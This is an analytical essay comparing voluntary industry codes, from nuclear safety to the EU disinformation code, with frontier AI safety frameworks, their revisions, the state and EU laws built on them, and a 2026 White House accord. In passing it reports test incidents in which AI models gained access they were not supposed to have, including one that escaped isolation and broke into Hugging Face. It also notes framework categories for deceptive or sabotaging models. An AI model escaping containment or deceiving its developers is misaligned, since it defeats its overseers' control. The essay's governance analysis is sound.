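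INPO's inspectors visit every American reactor about every two years, with experts from other nuclear companies on each team. The company's chief executive hears the criticism in person (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. INPO's ratings also affect what the company pays for insurance. When some members challenged INPO during its first five years, senior executives reviewed the dispute and gave INPO more authority, according to a presentation at CSIS.

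Firms rarely strengthen their own inspector, but nuclear companies had a reason to, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the main account of how this shared risk changed the industry. American law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary mainly in theory.

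INPO also had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. It was only after the shutdown that its pressure on the owner's board helped to remove the company's chairman and president, who both left in 1988.

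Even INPO's code may have delayed some binding regulation. INPO was months old when Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* presented it as the prototype for a private system that could replace the NRC. Congress kept the NRC, but critics thought the NRC left too much to the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987. Training is the clearest example. Congress told the NRC in 1982 to set requirements for training plant staff, but the NRC chose to rely on INPO's accreditation programme instead of writing a binding rule. The campaign group Public Citizen sued and won in 1990, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993.

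In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year, and now it does so less than once a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more from a plant that keeps running. Two decades of INPO reviews failed to prevent serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

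### The EU's code on disinformation

In 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms and advertisers to write a code on disinformation. They produced 15 commitments, and each company chose which ones to accept and would assess its own performance. The Sounding Board, a group of media, academic and civil society representatives, replied that the text contained "no compliance or enforcement tool" and was "by no means self-regulation".

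The European Commission accepted the code anyway, but as a first step. Its *Report on the implementation of the Communication "Tackling online disinformation"* (2018) promised a full assessment after 12 months and warned that the Commission might propose regulation if the results were poor. The Commission also asked platforms for monthly information before the 2019 European elections.

These checks showed what the code lacked. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020) found that it had made political advertising more transparent but that nobody could enforce it. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) blamed the shortcomings mainly on self-regulation. EUbusiness lists vague commitments and a lack of performance indicators among them. The 2022 version addressed many of these complaints with 44 commitments, divided into 128 specific measures, and required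 the largest platforms to report every six months with figures for each country. By then the EU was also adopting the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as threats to elections.

Platforms only partly complied with the stronger text. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, graded 859 pages of the first reports on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok averaged 2.0, and left out at least some of the required data for 58% of the measures that called for figures. Asked about teaching critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Twitter got the lowest possible score and left the code in May 2023. Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, rated the other four companies on eight commitments for early 2024. Of the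 32 ratings, 4 were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Both studies mainly graded what companies reported, so they don't show whether users saw less disinformation.

The code became part of the Digital Services Act's framework on 1 July 2025. Signatories now face annual independent audits, and regulators use the code as a benchmark for compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Joining is still voluntary, but a platform that stays out must show that its own measures work at least as well.

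Before the change took effect, the companies promised less. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, their services had signed up to an average of about 77 measures in 2022, but 53 in January 2025. The largest cut, 64%, was in support for fact-checkers. LinkedIn said that fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks, although it had assessed the risk from election misinformation as high. Google withdrew from two fact-checking commitments on which Botan and Meyer had rated it highly. In June 2025 it also announced that it would end a feature that had shown fact-checks in EU search results 120 million times every six months (*Report September 2025* (2025)).

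Whether the code is now stronger depends on how well companies keep the promises that remain. If a typical service used to carry out half of its 77 measures, it would now have to carry out almost three quarters of its 53 to match that number. Audits might push companies to do so, but many of the remaining measures concern how the code itself is run. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), the fact-checkers' network EFCSN still considers the text fit for purpose, but objects to companies that drop commitments and still present themselves as signatories.

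It is too early to judge the audits, which first cover the code in the 2025–2026 cycle (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). At the start of December 2026, companies had not yet published all of that year's documents, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that these documents don't address whether platforms keep users safe. Officials still have to press for fact-checking case by case. In August 2026, the EU told Meta and TikTok to do more fact-checking after a rumour of an open border apparently helped to set off a deadly rush into Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa (The Jakarta Post's *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026)).

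### Campaign groups and carbon rules

Governments can also give a private standard force by accepting it in their own programmes. *Blurred Lines* (Green, 2016) studied this for carbon offsets, which are emission cuts that one party pays for to make up for its own emissions. It found 39 private offset standards in 2014 and 41 countries with carbon policies that could use them. Twelve of those countries did, but only Canada, Switzerland and the United States let private standards play any part in meeting a legal obligation. The other nine used them in voluntary schemes.

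Countries with more campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) were more likely to recognise private standards. Those that recognised them had about four times as many active environmental NGOs as those that did not. When Australia consulted people in the offset market, for example, they argued for two private standards and the government accepted both. The number of firms with environmental certificates made no difference. A lack of expertise does not seem to explain why governments borrowed private rules either, because the countries that did so were mostly rich and most had their own rules too.

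This is a correlation across 41 countries, 28 of them in the EU. The groups doing the persuading had often written the standards, and some represented business. California, the strongest case, also began differently, because the state set up a private registry to prepare companies for a law it wasn't yet ready to pass. When it did pass the law, it used the registry's standards.

### The cases compared

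The table covers the codes for which all seven features are reasonably clear.

| Code | Threat of a law | Coverage | Independent checks | Published results | Penalty | Review date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (US) | Present at the start | Trade association members | None until 2005 | Emissions, by law | Expulsion, not used | None fixed | Added audits, with no detectable effect |
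| 33/50 | Unclear | 1,294 of 10,167 invited firms | None | Emissions, by law | None | 1992 and 1995 | Ended on schedule |
| German climate declaration | Two ordinances and a tax | 70% of industrial energy | Research institute | Yes | None | 2005 | Modestly stricter goals |
| European carmakers | Explicit | Nearly all | EU data | Yes | None | 2008 | Replaced by a stricter law |
| California leafy greens | State bills | 99% | State inspectors | Totals | Loss of certification | None fixed | Tightened after outbreaks |
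| Responsibility Deal | Weak | 776 organisations | None | Firms' own reports | None | None fixed | Lapsed |
| UK sugar programme | Vague, except for milk drinks | Main sugary foods | Government data | Yes | None | 2020 | Target missed; only milk drinks face a levy |
| Derivatives framework | Fading | Six firms | Outside auditors | To regulators only | None | None fixed | Little change before the 2010 law |
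| Investment bank supervision | EU directive | All five main banks | SEC staff | No | Loss of easier capital rules | None fixed | Collapsed in 2008 |
| Rating agencies | Faded in 2006 | Most large agencies | None | Agencies' own codes | None | About two years | Replaced by law after the crisis |
| Scam refunds | Strong | 85% of transactions | Code's own reviewer | Yes | Weak | One year | Replaced by a stricter law |
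| FSC | None | With SFI, a third of US timberland | Accredited auditors | Yes | Loss of label | Five years | Tightened |
| SFI | None, but a rival label | See FSC | Accredited auditors | Yes | Loss of label | Five years | Tightened less |
| INPO | Strong and lasting | All US reactors | Peer inspectors | No | Insurance costs, pressure on boards | None fixed | Gained authority |
| EU disinformation code | Explicit | Main platforms except X | None until 2025 | Every six months | Indirect, since 2025 | 12 months | Stronger text, fewer promises |

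Wide coverage does little to separate the codes that tightened from those that didn't. The investment bank programme covered every main firm and still failed. Formal penalties don't separate them well either. The carmakers' agreement had none and still led to a strict law, whereas Responsible Care's power to expel members went unused. Five other conditions look more important for a ratchet:

1. The threat of a law outlasts the signing. The NRC could close a plant at any time, whereas the threat behind the derivatives framework had faded by the time the banks announced it.
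2. Somebody other than the firms collects comparable results, and people with power over the firms see them. Legislators saw the carmakers' emissions and the banks' refund rates. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but they reach executives who can replace a plant's managers.
3. An early review leads to a decision. The disinformation code had its first full assessment after a year, while the carmakers had ten years before their final test.
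4. Members suffer from one another's failures and can find out who is failing. This was true of nuclear plants and lettuce growers. American chemical companies shared a reputation too, but without inspections the careless ones could free-ride.
5. An outside group knows enough to name what is missing and keeps asking for it, as Which? did over scam refunds.

The codes that stagnated tended to let firms choose easy promises and report on themselves, and nobody had to decide what to do if the firms fell short. A review date doesn't help much if nothing happens when it passes. Britain's food companies missed their 2020 sugar target by a wide margin, and most of the foods it covered still have no tax or binding limit.

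Fifteen codes are too few to show that these conditions cause tightening, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a government that makes a serious threat usually collects data as well. The sample is also biased towards famous codes, because researchers write about the ones that produced a scandal, a law or a surprising success. A code that stayed unchanged for twenty years would probably not have been studied.

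Crises drove many of the changes. INPO followed Three Mile Island, the lettuce agreement followed the spinach outbreak, and the 2008 crash ended three of the financial codes. After a disaster, firms and officials may accept inspections they would have refused a year earlier, whatever the existing code contains. The clearest exceptions are the carmakers' agreement and the scam refund code, where officials moved to a stricter law on the basis of routine data.

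## Have frontier AI frameworks grown stronger or weaker?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, and dropped its promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Version 3.0 instead lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors and, separately, those it thinks all leading developers would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if other developers don't.

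Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly.

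Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. They also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were also critical at first. They argue that the old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a real pause would have alarmed governments far more than a published report can. They add that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.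 On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would include outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the promise was. The 2023 version let the company loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any rival that had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise was already conditional, but the default was still to keep the strong safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to justify lowering them. Since 2026 the default has been the weaker list, and Anthropic needs no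 special reason to stay with it.

### From threshold to safeguard

The if-then commitments in most frameworks follow the same four steps:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do to create a particular danger.
2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold or are close to it.
3. If a model has reached the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards. These may include filters that block dangerous requests, and security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
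4. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company holds back the model or stops developing it.

A company can weaken its framework at any of these steps, by raising the threshold, relying on an easier test, describing the safeguards more vaguely or making the halt conditional.

The first three steps have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for the first time, because it could not rule out that its new model needed them. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop more accurate filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, but other companies did begin using similar filters.

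### The first promises

The White House commitments of July 2023 set no threshold at which a test result would stop a release. Seven companies promised, among other things, to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

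Anthropic published its policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought its risk to medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, in which it defined "critical capability levels" and promised to test for them regularly, but was less definite about when it would stop.

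A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later. In less than a year, AI companies had gone from voluntarily promising to run tests to promising to stop if the results were bad enough, which is a clear example of a ratchet.

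### What the revisions added and removed

Later revisions weakened the promise to stop but added more reporting. The table compares Anthropic's earlier versions with the one it still listed as current in December 2026.

| Subject | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause, with an exception for careless rivals from 2024 | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its close rivals all have strong safeguards |
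| Theft of weights by governments | Strong security required at a higher threshold | Strong security recommended for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that the risks are acceptable | Safety projects and reports; a strong case only recommended |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A category of its own |
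| Regular reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards from 2024 | Overall risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Outside review | Input from experts | Required for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No commitment | Significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic's policy has become more prescriptive about what the company reports and less so about what it does. Its existing safeguards against biological weapons stayed in place, so the weakened commitments concern future models. The reports still have some value. Williams and Freund point out that no other leading AI company explains in such a structured way why it decided to go ahead with a model, or reports on internal models that could be dangerous before release.

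Anthropic's two new commitments to delay don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other if every close competitor can make a strong case that its models are safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

OpenAI had already made its safeguards partly conditional. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The revision also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk,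 because OpenAI decided that it didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. But the revision paid much more attention to the danger of misaligned models inside the company. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new text was clearly better but not much of a commitment, because it didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

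The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, in February 2025, added more detail on security and on models that deceive their developers. The company also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. The third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the list of risks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

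All three companies' frameworks therefore now depend partly on what competitors do. The result could resemble Manzini's "toughest firm principle", because if one developer skips a safeguard, the others may have grounds to relax theirs. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' better safeguards encourages stronger protection, but it applies only when those safeguards cost about the same.

### When Anthropic met its threshold

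In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. It did so in a document for investors, just before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

A company meets this threshold if AI progress is twice as fast as it would normally be, or if Anthropic expects it to be, as long as automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. No single model has to be capable of replacing the company's researchers. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would make it 81-fold (nine times nine). Anthropic based its decision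 on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

Under the version in force until February, the closest equivalent threshold required security strong enough to resist theft by governments. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its exception for careless rivals. Under the current version, it has to carry out a set of safety projects:

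- research into much stronger security
- complete records of its AI development, which AI systems check for suspicious behaviour
- systematic tests of whether its models are misaligned
- an internal team, or an automated system, that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

These projects require real work, and Anthropic finished the fourth in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But none of them requires the company to hold back a model.

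The old text might not have led to a pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and with several competitors close behind, Anthropic could probably have used its exception. In practice, the change may only have removed the need for Anthropic to argue publicly for using it.

The episode also gives some support to Karnofsky's side. A company that had to stop work on reaching a threshold would have been tempted to wait for conclusive proof that it had reached one. Anthropic instead declared this threshold met based on a forecast, perhaps partly because the consequences of doing so had become much milder. Securities law is another possible explanation, since investors can sue a company that hides important facts when it sells shares.

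Anthropic had also changed the threshold several times. The July 2026 revision clarified that steady or slowing overall AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable, but a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it has a lot of control over when it is met. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't.

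### Have companies kept their promises?

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. It scored the 16 signatories on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024.

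Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the 11 did not develop powerful models, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either, because a company could have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues see the main flaw in the commitments themselves, which gave nobody the job of monitoring them.

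The Seoul commitments had a clearer test, because signatories had to publish a framework by February 2025. By METR's count, only 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by the end of that year. The non-profit SaferAI graded those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored 52%. Much of the weakness therefore comes from companies not adopting what a competitor already does. The scores measure the quality of the texts, not whether companies follow them.

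Evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes mostly from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed some tests three days late and that others lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the added risk minimal. It responded in part by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which brought the rule closer to its practice. In August 2026 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders might never have learned of the gap without the new risk reports.

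In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks. It had come to that conclusion only the night before. Its 2025 framework calls for halting development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public, and under its framework, OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

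Outside reviewers have recently begun to test the companies' reasoning. METR (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's first risk report that its models posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, the report relied on a small survey of staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the automation threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the company said so. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

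These reviews are far more searching than the private food audits that rated dangerous plants "superior", and METR published its disagreements. But Anthropic still controls much of what readers can see. In October 2026 it had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did not cut anything. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had better access and the right to say when Anthropic had removed something. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be a good safety reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

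### What the law added

Three sets of rules have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice under the AI Act dates from July 2025.

| Rules | What they added | What they left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A duty to publish a framework and follow it; reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; protection for whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and when to stop |
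| RAISE Act | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours; a state office to oversee developers; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same |
| EU code | Four risks that every developer must assess; a decision that the risks are acceptable before release; outside evaluation in most cases; incident reports; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | How to test, and how much risk is acceptable |

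The main change is that a company can now break the law by breaking its own promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Before SB 53, a dispute like this would have affected only the company's reputation. But the legal risk also gives other companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, much as the risk of lawsuits does in other industries.

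A company that must follow its framework can still weaken it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026 and says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). This lets a company experiment with stricter safeguards without being fined for falling short, but it also leaves those safeguards as easy to withdraw as before.

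OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, but a year later the EU code brought back a closely related one, harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the four risks that the code requires: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, but a developer that follows the EU code still has to assess them. A binding list of risks can therefore stop a framework's scope from shrinking, even when the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

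So far, writing frameworks into law has only strengthened disclosure. It made reporting compulsory for large developers, including any that would never have volunteered, and added penalties for failing to report. Voluntary frameworks helped make this possible, because legislators could require what several companies were already doing.

There are signs of a ceiling on the level of safety itself in the United States. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53, which was based on what companies already did. The final law has smaller fines and no such ban. However, industry lobbying and the wish for consistent state rules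 could have produced the same result without any voluntary frameworks, and Illinois's stricter law is evidence that states could still go further.

The EU code is harder to describe as a ceiling, because it requires developers to decide before release whether the risks are acceptable, and not to go ahead if they aren't. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, which Anthropic has since made conditional. The code's strength will depend on whether regulators, who have been able to impose fines only since August 2026, are willing to challenge a company's own definition of acceptable risk.

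## Have voluntary AI commitments delayed binding rules?

California and New York turned company frameworks into law, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. The industry's voluntary commitments are one possible reason. The best test of this explanation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, the same day a senator tried to pass a binding alternative.

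In the months before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models gained access they were not supposed to have. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Several AI executives had also called for slower development. A voluntary code can forestall a law only if the law has a real chance of passing, and that chance looked better that September than it had for years.

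### What the companies signed

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control in the text:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it.
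2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's wording is softer than some news coverage suggested. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the document "mandates" the four layers, but the signatories wrote that companies "should implement" them. They were firmer in the last sentence, declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also wrote that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

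The accord has no penalty for a breach and no public enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", and he answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why the public should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves.

The accord is a weak code by most of the measures used for the battery makers. It requires activities rather than results, and none of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. In that respect it is weaker than what companies promised in Seoul in 2024. Using an outside auditor is better than self-reporting, but each company picks its own auditor, as food suppliers do. The companies also agreed to write the safety standards themselves, at regular meetings. Coverage is better, although Amazon did not sign.

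The White House accord's direct benefit is probably modest. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices. The accord is most likely to change something at companies that had no outside reviewer or no board committee for safety.

The accord was also the administration's second voluntary arrangement in about two months. The first was the August framework for government review of new models, which officials kept private, whereas the accord's text was public. Advocates complained about the framework's secrecy in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty days before the accord was signed.

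### The same day in Congress

While the executives had lunch with Trump, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

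| Subject | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Checks before release | The company's own controls, with an outside auditor to assess them | The board gets access to a new model at least 45 days before release |
| Safety plans | Controls that each company designs | Required by law |
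| Incidents | The company fixes them | The company reports them within 30 days, or 72 hours if they pose an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", presented AI as a race with China, and warned Congress not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

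Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, criticized self-regulation, asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

Outside the White House after the lunch, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any bill or describe a law he would support. He instead praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review".

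### Why supporters wanted an accord

The accord's clearest advantage was speed. Six companies could start work the day they signed, whereas Warner's board would have needed a law, a budget, staff and standards before it could examine any models. If the risks were as urgent as the summer's incidents suggested, a few months of better controls had some value, even to people who wanted a law.

Supporters also valued flexibility. The signatories agreed to update their standards as models improve, which a company can do much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Johnson similarly said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pace of change is a good argument against putting detailed technical rules in a statute, but a weaker one against Warner's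 bill, which would have left the technical standards to a board.

Trump gave a third reason, that frontier models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". But the accord depends on outside auditors doing that. If they can assess a company's controls, a public agency with the right staff presumably could too.

Some supporters saw the accord as a first step that later measures could build on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start", and that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, hoped the industry could work out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification, and that this process would guide state legislatures. In *The Joint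 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the path to self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it left other questions unanswered.

Other supporters sounded as though the accord had finished the work. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and Basu read his statement that way. The accord will lead to further steps only if people with power keep asking for them. Amodei did so in November by proposing legislation with outside testing. The survey experiments suggest that this matters, because people seem more willing to support a law when they don't expect companies to oppose it.

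### Did the accord delay a law?

The argument that the accord delayed binding rules rests mainly on Speaker Johnson's words and on the timing. Johnson largely controls which bills the House votes on, and when the subject of legislation came up, he talked about a voluntary code. Arthur Levitt of the SEC used the derivatives framework in much the same way in 1995. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the accord "really is a form of protection". The accord also came when doing nothing was most embarrassing, and it gave politicians who did not want a law something to show worried voters.

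The evidence against a delay is stronger, at least for that day. At 4:43 on the morning of the signing, hours before the lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill. Both senators said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The accord could have contributed to this only if senators had put less effort into the talks because they expected a White House deal. That is possible in principle, since firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model change their behaviour when they expect a voluntary programme, but Cruz blamed disagreement over the bill itself.

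Warner's bill had almost no chance of becoming law that day, with or without the accord. It needed the consent of every senator, and Cruz's objections to the board's power and to state laws would have applied even if the companies had signed nothing. He may have had other reasons that he didn't state, but he could hardly have relied on the accord's details, because the White House did not release it until later that day.

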